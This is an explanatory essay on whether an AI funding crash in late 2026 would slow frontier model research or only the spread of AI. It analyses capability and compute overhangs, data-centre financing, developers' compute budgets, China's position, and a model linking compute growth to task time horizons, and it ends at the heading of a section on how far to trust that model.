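# Would an AI Funding Crash Slow Frontier Research or Only the Spread of AI?

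## What is the difference between the AI frontier and its diffusion?

An AI funding crash is a large and lasting fall in the money available to artificial intelligence. A great deal of money is at stake, as five American technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. A crash might slow frontier research, which is done by the few companies that build the most advanced models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It might also slow diffusion, the spread of AI into offices, hospitals and homes. The pace of frontier research depends on a handful of developers who need enormous numbers of chips, while diffusion depends on millions of firms and households deciding whether to change how they work, so a crash could hit one group and largely spare the other.

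Frontier capability means what the most advanced AI models can do at a given time, including models their makers have not released. The definition covers unreleased models because developers train some that never reach the public, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) puts the length of task that the best models could reliably finish at about one minute in 2022 and more than 30 minutes by January 2026, a doubling roughly every seven months. Newer models have since completed longer tasks.

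Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by people and firms. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted at least 700 million people who used leading AI systems every week. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Diffusion therefore differed at least fivefold between places, while the frontier was the same for everyone. The time between a technology's invention and its wide use is called its diffusion lag. AI's lag looks short so far, since people adopted it faster than the personal computer, although a weekly user may only ask a chatbot one question a week.

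Economists pay particular attention to diffusion when they study general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy and which prompt further inventions wherever they are used. Electricity is the standard example, since factories, railways and kitchens each needed their own machines before they could make much use of it. OpenAI compares AI to steam engines and semiconductors, and argues that the largest economic gains came when people put such inventions to everyday use. OpenAI sells AI subscriptions, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

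### Two kinds of overhang

The capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI can do and what people use it for. OpenAI found this gap among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to large organisations. Their employers had already paid for data analysis and for reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, but 19 per cent of users had never used data analysis and 14 per cent had never used reasoning.

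OpenAI also compares heavy users with typical ones on the same $20 monthly plan. A user at the 95th percentile uses about seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee uses about fifteen times as much. These figures measure differences between people, which OpenAI concedes are an imperfect proxy for what the models could do at their limit. A median user who mostly wants emails tidied may need nothing more. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, suspects that talk of a gap lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it lacks a clear market for its product. If Evans is right, some of the overhang will never close, because nobody wants the extra capability.

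OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) measures the gap, or overhang, against the value people get from AI, so a firm could use AI all day, gain little, and not narrow the gap. Use is easier to measure than value, because a company can count what people do with a tool long before anyone can tell what they gained from it.

A compute overhang is computing power, or "compute", that exists or that a developer could quickly buy, but that nobody yet uses to train the largest possible models. *Hardware overhang*, a page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* finds no agreed meaning among researchers and proposes the definition closest to the one used here, that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could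 quickly scale up the largest training runs.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A developer with enough money could have bid for some of the rest. But other customers were already using much of it, so the remainder is best read as an upper limit on the overhang.

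A crash might enlarge this overhang if training runs stopped growing while chips kept getting cheaper. It is less clear what would happen when funding returned. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simple models. In one, a laboratory that has stopped scaling up catches up with where it would have been, and in the other, it resumes at the old rate and never recovers the lost time. The actual outcome would probably fall somewhere between the two.

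### What compute is for, and who pays

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the main training runs that produce finished models. Experiment compute goes into research trials, most of which test whether an idea works before anyone commits to a main run. Inference compute runs the finished models for users.

Final training runs take a small share of AI developers' research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute when they went public, and final runs took about 23 per cent of it at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. The sample is only three companies, and the estimates have wide error bars. Still, the pattern held at very different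 scales of spending, so a cut in research compute would fall largely on experiments.

Experiments matter because they produce software progress, meaning better training methods that yield more capability from the same compute. AI now does part of this research. The usual measure of its help is the labour speed-up, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it.

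Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. Customers pay for inference as they use it, whereas an experiment brings in revenue only through a later model, if at all. A developer short of cash would therefore have good reason to cut research before inference, which is one argument for expecting a funding crash to slow the frontier before it slows diffusion.

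Developers' costs have grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Customers have so far covered this spending, which was 58 per cent of that quarter's revenue according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. But someone has to build the data centres years before the customers pay, and developers rarely do so themselves.

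A few very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, build most AI data centres. These companies are called hyperscalers, and the money they spend on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply is called capital spending. Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the AI developer Anthropic rents compute from all three companies, which have also invested in it, buy its models and compete with it.

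Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips, which they usually buy with borrowed money. Chip makers increasingly use their own credit to help buyers borrow. Nvidia, the largest chip maker, has invested in its customers and backed loans for their data centres, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces one set of deals that finance computing capacity for Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion of loans to a company that exists only to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the racks. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more of these systems go into service, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Other borrowers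 raised about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents these and provides the capacity to Anthropic, and Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent.

Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest slice of debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that it does not. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the unsupported slice is also repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That may well have been right in August 2026, but the evidence comes from a time when lenders were eager to lend, and in a crash they would not be.

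### Three depths of a crash

A funding crash may lower only share prices. A deeper crash also makes it harder for companies to raise money, as lenders charge more interest or turn borrowers away and investors decline to buy new shares. Researchers lose compute only if the crash is severe enough that companies cut real spending by cancelling chip orders, halting construction and running fewer experiments.

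The sell-off of November 2026, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10 per cent in a week, was at first a fall in share prices. A smaller fall at the end of October had shown that spending can continue when share prices drop. The Nasdaq 100 lost about $1 trillion in value, yet Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon all signalled that week that they would keep investing in data centres and chips (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*). Investors were selling partly because the companies planned to keep spending.

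A fall in a company's share price does not reduce its cash. Investors trade the shares with each other, and the company keeps the money it received when it first sold them. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in late October.

Contracts also keep spending going. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists purchases and leases that Anthropic has promised to pay for, and a lower share price does not cancel them. Very large data centres also take years to build. Epoch AI gives two years for one in Abilene, Texas, and four to five for one that Meta plans, so companies have already made the decisions behind a good part of the compute due next year.

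Spending could still fall, because companies may fail to meet their commitments and some commitments are short. About half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter, $5.0 billion of $9.9 billion, came under short-term deals, which a developer can drop far sooner than a five-year lease.

Free cash flow, the money left from running the business after capital spending, turned negative in 2026 at most of the American hyperscalers. Croucher cites this finding from Puga (2026), *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, published by the European Central Bank (ECB). Companies in that position need lenders to keep building at the same rate. The ECB worries that debt could carry losses from share markets into other parts of the financial system, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).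 The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. If a fall in share prices leads to spending cuts, it will most likely do so through credit.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose frontier capability advances at speed F and use grows at speed U, measured on the same scale. The capability overhang, which is the gap between capability and use, then grows at F − U. Nobody has such a scale, so we can't calculate a number, but we can still use the formula to rank the cases. OpenAI judged in January 2026 that the overhang was widening, which means F was larger than U, and the table starts from that condition.

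| Frontier | Diffusion | Capability overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace | Keeps its pace | Goes on widening as before |
| Slows | Keeps its pace | Widens more slowly, or shrinks if F falls below U |
| Keeps its pace | Slows | Widens faster |
| Slows | Slows | Widens faster if use loses more speed than the frontier, more slowly if it loses less |

A crash could plausibly lead to either of the middle rows. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that companies with deep pockets and strong convictions could buy compute at a small fraction of its cost and perhaps speed up their research. If ordinary firms were putting off new projects at the same time, the overhang would widen faster. The article also considers a crash that scares off the wider pool of investors and delays the most advanced AI. People could then keep finding uses for existing models while the frontier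 barely moved.

The newest dangers arise with the most capable models, which are the focus of Bengio and colleagues, so slower progress at the frontier would give researchers and governments more time to make AI safe before those dangers arrive. A crash that slowed only diffusion would not delay the dangers, and firms, officials and the public would have less experience of AI when they had to deal with them.

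## How does a fall in AI share prices reach the companies that build frontier models?

A fall in AI share prices makes lenders and investors more cautious, so the companies that own data centres find it harder to raise money and may build less. If they do, frontier developers have less compute to rent and must decide how to split it between research and paying customers. The effect can fade or stop at any of these steps. By early December 2026 the sell-off had affected borrowing and fundraising, but no hyperscaler had announced a cut to its 2027 spending, and no frontier developer had publicly cut its research for lack of money.

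### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The trouble started among companies that build and run data centres. According to Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*, several of them delayed or withdrew plans to list their shares in early October, including Firmus Grid, an Australian neocloud. Investors moved into chip makers and then into hyperscalers, which looked safer, before selling those too. Brad Conger, chief investment officer at the investment firm Hirtle & Co., told the magazine that no single event set off the selling and that expectations had been too high. Investors had been losing confidence since June, when the price of using AI models fell considerably, which suggested that demand had limits.

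The Nasdaq Composite index reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November, an index of American chip companies fell by as much as 11.2 per cent (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Two days earlier, American voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict new data centres, and investors feared a slower buildout (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026).

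In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the Nasdaq fell 10 per cent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Croucher points to several simultaneous causes: yields on ten-year American government bonds were near 5 per cent, the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal. Nvidia's shares rose 30 per cent on the day its board reinstated Huang, so part of the fall had little to do with AI's prospects. Selling resumed on 4 December after a report that OpenAI was missing its sales target.

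These causes would affect developers differently. Higher interest rates make every new data centre more expensive. Hostile voters could block a data centre even if financing were free. A scandal at Nvidia would hardly change what anyone can afford to build.

### How lower share prices make borrowing harder

Lenders care about a borrower's share price because shareholders lose their money before lenders do. When a heavily indebted company's shares lose value, its lenders have less protection against losses, and the company can raise less by selling new shares. Neoclouds are most affected because they borrow to buy their chips.

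CoreWeave, one of the leading neoclouds, is an example. An investor who holds its debt can buy a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company fails to repay. The spread is the yearly price of this insurance, so a spread of 5 percentage points means paying $500,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. On 5 November the spread on CoreWeave's five-year swaps rose to a record, Reuters reported, and its shares had lost at least half their value in a month.

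Higher interest rates alone would not make compute much more expensive. One answer to the forum question *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion to build, including chips. Renting it costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. If the owner borrowed the whole sum, each extra percentage point of interest would add $400 million to $500 million a year, or about 3 to 5 per cent of the rent. This rough, informal estimate suggests that a developer could absorb a few extra points, though a neocloud could not build at all if no one would lend to it.

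Investors have largely stopped buying shares in neoclouds that want to list, Institutional Investor reports, and even Meta, one of the largest spenders on AI, now pays more to borrow. Nvidia, which had been helping its customers finance their purchases, has promised to be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

Much of the industry's debt is hard to see. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on the big technology companies' books. That is more than five times what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. The ECB does not consider banks' direct exposure to AI material, but banks have strong links with funds and other lenders that could suffer losses. AI companies are therefore probably at greater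 risk from nervous bond buyers and private funds than from a banking crisis like that of 2008.

Slow adoption of AI can also cause share prices to fall. The ECB warns that investors could lose confidence if news about the speed of adoption disappoints them. Firms might delay using AI for non-financial reasons, such as poor data or cautious managers. Investors would then expect lower profits, share prices would fall, and developers would find it harder to pay for frontier research.

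### What the hyperscalers had cut by December

Hyperscalers have large incomes from other businesses, so they depend less on lenders than neoclouds do. The ECB found in November that free cash flow had turned negative at most American hyperscalers. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, when its capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Its businesses still produced about $42 billion in cash, which covered 82 per cent of that spending. If it could no longer borrow, Alphabet could bring its free cash flow back to zero by cutting capital spending by about 18 per cent.

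That calculation assumes that the older businesses keep bringing in cash. *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters and that sales at Amazon's own online shops rose by only 2 per cent. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after publishing its results but kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion during the year.

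The four largest spenders had mostly raised their spending plans for 2026 as the year went on. The table uses figures collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Where a company gave a range, the rise since January is calculated from the midpoints. Microsoft's January figure is an estimate.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of October | Rise since January | Change since July |
|---|---|---|---|
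| Microsoft | $170 billion | up to $30 billion | $5 billion lower |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | about $15 billion | bottom of range $5 billion higher |
| Google | $195–205 billion | about $20 billion | none |
| Amazon | $220 billion | $20 billion | none |
| All four | $720–740 billion | about $85 billion | top of range $5 billion lower |

Of the four companies, only Microsoft lowered its plan in October, by $5 billion, and it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They had spent about $515 billion since January, which left $205 billion to $225 billion in their plans for the last quarter. So even before the worst of the sell-off, their plans implied that spending would roughly level off at the end of the year.

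In October the companies described their 2027 plans only in general terms, so there was no firm figure to cut. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, still expected hyperscalers and other large technology companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, but he now thought the growth rate would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Spending can keep rising after its growth rate peaks, so he was forecasting a slowdown, not yet a crash.

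The changes hyperscalers had already made were smaller. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data centre projects by the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said that building in the United States would be harder and that every hyperscaler was considering sites abroad.

Analysts expected the larger losses to come later. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 per cent of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. Ives guessed that at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned there would never go ahead. Both estimates came after the elections, so they reflect trouble with permits more than a shortage of money. A funding crash would add to that trouble.

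### Why compute falls less than spending

Each year's spending adds chips and buildings to those bought in earlier years, so a spending cut reduces the compute available to developers by a smaller proportion. Suppose that installed compute is on course to triple in a year, from one unit to three. If companies halve their spending and add one unit instead of two, they finish the year with two units, which is a third below the plan but still double what they started with.

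More generally, if compute would have grown by a factor of g in a year and builders cut their additions by a fraction c, compute at the end of the year is 1 + (1 − c)(g − 1) times the starting amount. For example, if compute was going to triple, UBS's figure of a 30 per cent loss of additions gives 1 + 0.7 × 2, or 2.4 times the starting amount, which is 20 per cent below the plan. The formula assumes that builders pay the same price for each unit of compute.

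A longer slowdown does much more damage. The table starts with one unit of installed compute and follows it for three years.

| What builders do | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple installed compute every year, as planned | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Add half of what they had planned each year | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Add the same amount each year as they did last year | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3 |
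| Add nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, builders keep their spending flat instead of increasing it, and after three years they have one-ninth of the compute they had planned. Flat spending would therefore hold back the frontier more than a one-year cut that builders soon reversed, although it would look far less alarming in the news. Real builders would do somewhat better because chips improve, so the same money buys more compute each year, but old chips eventually wear out, which reduces this gain.

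Tripling is an assumption, but not an extreme one. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) infers from Anthropic's contracts that Anthropic's power capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, nearly doubling every year. Compute would grow faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

Chip supply was also still tight in November. Micron, a large maker of memory chips, had already sold 75 per cent of its 2027 output (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). When supply is that tight, another buyer would probably take any cancelled order. A mild crash might therefore move compute from weak companies to strong ones without reducing the total by much.

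### How developers divide their compute

A fall in compute does not affect every use of it equally. Anthropic's securities filings give the clearest view of this, because the company had to disclose its costs before listing its shares. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers. These figures come from the October version of the filing, and the November version adds the third quarter, when the compute bill rose to $9.9 billion.

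Anthropic's revenue in the first half was $16.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The compute that served its customers cost less than $3 billion, under a fifth of that revenue. A developer short of cash therefore has a strong reason to cover the whole shortfall by cutting research.

A rough calculation for Anthropic shows how severe that could be. Its third-quarter revenue was slightly higher than its revenue for the whole first half, so serving customers probably took about $3 billion of compute at most. That left nearly $7 billion, mainly for research. If Anthropic had given up all its short-term compute deals, which cost $5.0 billion that quarter, its total compute spending would have fallen by about half, to $4.9 billion. After serving customers, it would have had about $1.9 billion for everything else, a fall of more than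 70 per cent.

The loss of computing power would be somewhat smaller than those sums suggest. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, so the short-term half of the bill bought less than half of the chips. Anthropic is also far from having to make this choice, because it has a great deal of cash.

The argument that a developer short of money would move compute from research to customers also assumes that more customers are waiting. Five dollars of revenue per dollar of compute is an average, and the next dollar of compute may bring in much less. In a recession, customers might use AI less, leaving the developer with idle chips that researchers could use, as long as the developer could still pay for them.

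OpenAI may face both shortages. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that the company's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, and that it had expected nearly 20 per cent more.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep funding research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A developer that cut research to serve this year's customers could have a worse model to sell next year. A company would probably protect its research if it had two years of cash, but could not if it had only two months' worth.

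Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave security and alignment as the reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Which developers could carry on

Google is among the safest because it designs its own AI chips, owns data centres and pays for most of its building from its own income. The forum answer on how long funding can last gives a similar view of Google and Meta. The writer expects that each could keep running about 5 gigawatts even if AI improved little, but that this would still mean a slowdown, because on the current trend each developer would want 5 gigawatts for a single training system by 2028.

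But Google has tied part of its income to Anthropic. Rijo reports that Anthropic has promised to buy about $121.3 billion of Google's cloud services, nearly a year of Google Cloud's revenue at the current rate. Google has also invested in Anthropic and agreed to finance some of its equipment. If Anthropic could not pay, Google would lose a very large customer while its investment shrank.

Anthropic went public on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off, with a sale of $81.3 billion of shares. The banks that ran the sale had an option to buy 15 per cent more, which brought the total to more than $93 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated two days before the listing, set out a plan to sell 825 million shares for at most $78 each, which would have raised about $64 billion before the option. Anthropic evidently enlarged the sale in the worst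 week for technology shares since 2020. The shares fell below their $80 debut price within days, but Anthropic kept its part of the money.

A low share price now has limited effect on Anthropic. Its founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a special share, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors, so outside shareholders cannot vote to cut research. They can only sell their shares, which hurts Anthropic if it needs to issue more or if its researchers, who are partly paid in shares, start looking for other jobs.

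Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That would have covered operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for about two years, even with no revenue. The share sale added more than a year.

Anthropic's risk lies further ahead. It has promised to spend about $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Running 30 gigawatts at the forum answer's prices would cost $300 billion to $450 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue growth is slowing quickly, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. If it held at 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would pass $300 billion a year within about twelve months. Price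 cuts and discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

Some of these commitments are less binding than they appear. Anthropic has agreed to use up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, Forlini reports. The contracts carry a 90-day notice period, according to *Anthropic, First Read*, by the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). The short notice period could save Anthropic money in a crash, but it may make the compute less secure. Anthropic also warns that the cloud companies it rents from could "prioritize their own compute needs". In a shortage, Google or Microsoft might serve its own researchers before Anthropic's.

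OpenAI has less room to absorb a loss of funding. In 2025 it reportedly took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, with close to half of that spending going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats the accounts behind these figures as reported and not officially filed. OpenAI's revenue has since grown several times over, but it was still raising money from private investors in December, when it reportedly cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. The full $20 billion would have been slightly less than its 2025 operating loss.

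OpenAI also lowered the valuation it sought from investors to $1.25 trillion. At that price, $20 billion buys only 1.6 per cent of the company. OpenAI could probably raise much more by accepting a lower price, so in December new money had become more expensive but had not run out. The company plans to list its shares in 2027, and another fall in the market could make that harder.

Neoclouds are in the weakest position, because they carry heavy debts and cannot easily sell new shares. If one went bankrupt, its creditors would take over its chips and want to rent them out. Google or Anthropic could then end up with compute bought for another customer. The greater loss to frontier research would be the data centres that the neocloud never built.

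### Would a crash help China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) sets out the case that China would gain from a crash. American companies would run short of money, cut staff and raise prices, and might turn to defence contracts for a steady income. Chinese developers would suffer less, since some of their money comes from the state. They also offer cheaper models that anyone can download, and could win customers in poorer countries, which would then find it expensive to switch back.

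Later events have contradicted part of this argument. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, wrote in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, but they have continued to progress in 2026. It also expected American companies to respond to a crash by raising prices, but Anthropic was cutting its prices before and during the sell-off. Cheap Chinese models might help cause a crash as well as benefit from one. The Brussels Times reports that the ECB lists competition from cheaper models among the threats to AI companies' expected earnings.

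Not all Chinese developers rely on the state. MiniMax and Z.ai, whose research budgets became known when they went public, depend partly on share investors. A worldwide fall in AI shares would make it harder for them to raise money, though the Chinese government might step in.

Compute is a larger obstacle at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that the Huawei site, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

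If Colossus 2 stopped growing and Horinger tripled its compute every year, Horinger would catch up in about two and a half years. If a crash instead halved American additions, the American site might still double each year, and Horinger would need more than six years. Huawei's small output makes it doubtful that it could make chips fast enough for Horinger to keep tripling. Two data centres cannot represent two countries, but the gap is wide enough that a short crash would not close it.

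A crash might help China get better chips from abroad. The American government said in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. If American companies cancelled their orders, Nvidia would have more chips to sell and more reason to lobby for such exports. But Chatham House thinks the government might instead respond to a crash by tightening export controls.

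China is more likely to gain in the spread of AI than at the frontier. A hospital or small firm in a poorer country does not need the most advanced model, and a cheap one it can run itself may be good enough. If American developers raised prices or closed unprofitable services, Chinese models could replace them within months, without any new data centre on the scale of Colossus 2.

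## How much does frontier progress slow when computing power stops growing?

If a crash stopped frontier developers' compute from growing, their models would keep improving, but probably much more slowly. In a worked example based on the main model of this slowdown, three years without extra compute produce roughly as much progress as seven or eight months did before 2024. The actual slowdown might be smaller, because AI has lately improved faster than compute growth alone would explain.

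### The model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks, usually at a 50 per cent success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon describes how hard a task is, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The compute that developers used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that links the two trends.

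In its first equation, the time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by the software level A:

H = F(A × C)

If A doubles, a developer can get the same model with half the compute, so economists and AI researchers often call A × C "effective compute". At this stage, Whitfill and colleagues assume only that the function F is smooth.

The second equation describes how quickly software improves:

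dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − b) × E^l

Here dA/dt is the speed of improvement and E is experiment compute. l measures how much faster software improves when a developer runs more experiments, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software gets better. The equation does not include researchers' labour.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to E^l / A^b. If E grows steadily, this ratio rises when software grows too slowly to keep up, so software growth speeds up, and it falls when software grows too fast, so software growth slows down. Software growth therefore settles at the rate that keeps the ratio fixed, which is l/b times the growth rate of E. With compute growing as fast as it has, software growth gets halfway to that rate within months.

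The growth of the horizon follows from this. Let e be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of C. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, the horizon grows at

e × (1 + l/b) × g

Whitfill and colleagues argue that e has been constant, because otherwise the horizon and compute could not both have grown steadily for six years. If so, everything in front of g is constant, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute had been rising 3.3 times a year, halving its growth rate would reduce that to about 1.8 times a year, since these are compound rates. The horizon would then take 14 months to double instead of seven.

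### The test on Llama and Qwen

If e is constant, models that use the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families, which each come in several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They also ran Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

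A single slope for all 30 data points explained most of the variation, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The trend flattened among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little data for their size and used their compute inefficiently. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same prediction error, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

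This test gives an estimate of about 0.45 for e, so ten times the effective compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The test supports only the first equation. All the models in a family share the same software, so comparing them cannot show whether experiment compute drives software progress.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues then modelled what would happen if compute grew as OpenAI planned in 2025. The plan, which the technology news site The Information reported that September, implied that OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, AI completes one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

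The delay is longer at higher reliability because the 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. When compute slows, it therefore has further to grow to reach a given length, and more of that growth happens at the slower pace. For the same reason, a crash would delay distant milestones by more than near ones.

These forecasts describe a mild slowdown that OpenAI chose for itself, years ahead. A crash could bring a larger one sooner.

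### What three years of flat compute would do

If compute stops growing altogether, so that g is zero, the proportional rule gives no progress at all. That is true only in the very long run, because software keeps improving for years while developers run the same number of experiments. Estimating how fast it improves requires going back to the second equation and choosing a value for b.

When b = 1, the term A^(1 − b) equals 1, so the speed of software progress depends only on experiment compute. With flat experiment compute, software improves by the same absolute amount every year. If software had been improving by a factor of 3.5 a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues infer from METR's data, though their range is wide, a software level of 1 would initially grow by about 1.25 a year, the natural logarithm of 3.5. With flat compute, software would keep adding 1.25 a year instead of compounding.

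The table also applies this to the horizon, with e at 0.45. It assumes that training compute had also been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and stops growing. Every quantity starts at 1.

| Years since compute stopped growing | Software, flat compute | Software, on trend | Time horizon, flat compute | Time horizon, on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 12 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
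| 3 | 4.8 | 43 | 2.0 | 30 |

After three years the horizon has doubled once, whereas the trend of one doubling about every seven months would have made it 30 times longer.

The value b = 1 is illustrative. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts l/b at about 0.95, which fits b = 1 only if l is also close to 1. With b = 0.5, software would reach 8.3 after three years, and with b = 2 it would reach 2.9. The horizon would then be 1.6 to 2.6 times its starting length, so the choice of b matters much less than the loss of compute growth.

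A developer could reduce the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training. Final training runs take only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so doubling their share would lengthen the horizon by about 37 per cent, or roughly three months of normal progress, while cutting compute for experiments by only a ninth. But a developer couldn't keep doing this for long. If training compute kept growing 3.5-fold a year while the total stayed flat, it would leave nothing for experiments in less than two years.

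Flat compute is also a harsher assumption than flat spending. With flat spending, installed compute would still triple in three years, instead of in one year as planned. At a third of the planned growth rate, the horizon would double about every 21 months under the proportional rule.

### How far to trust the model

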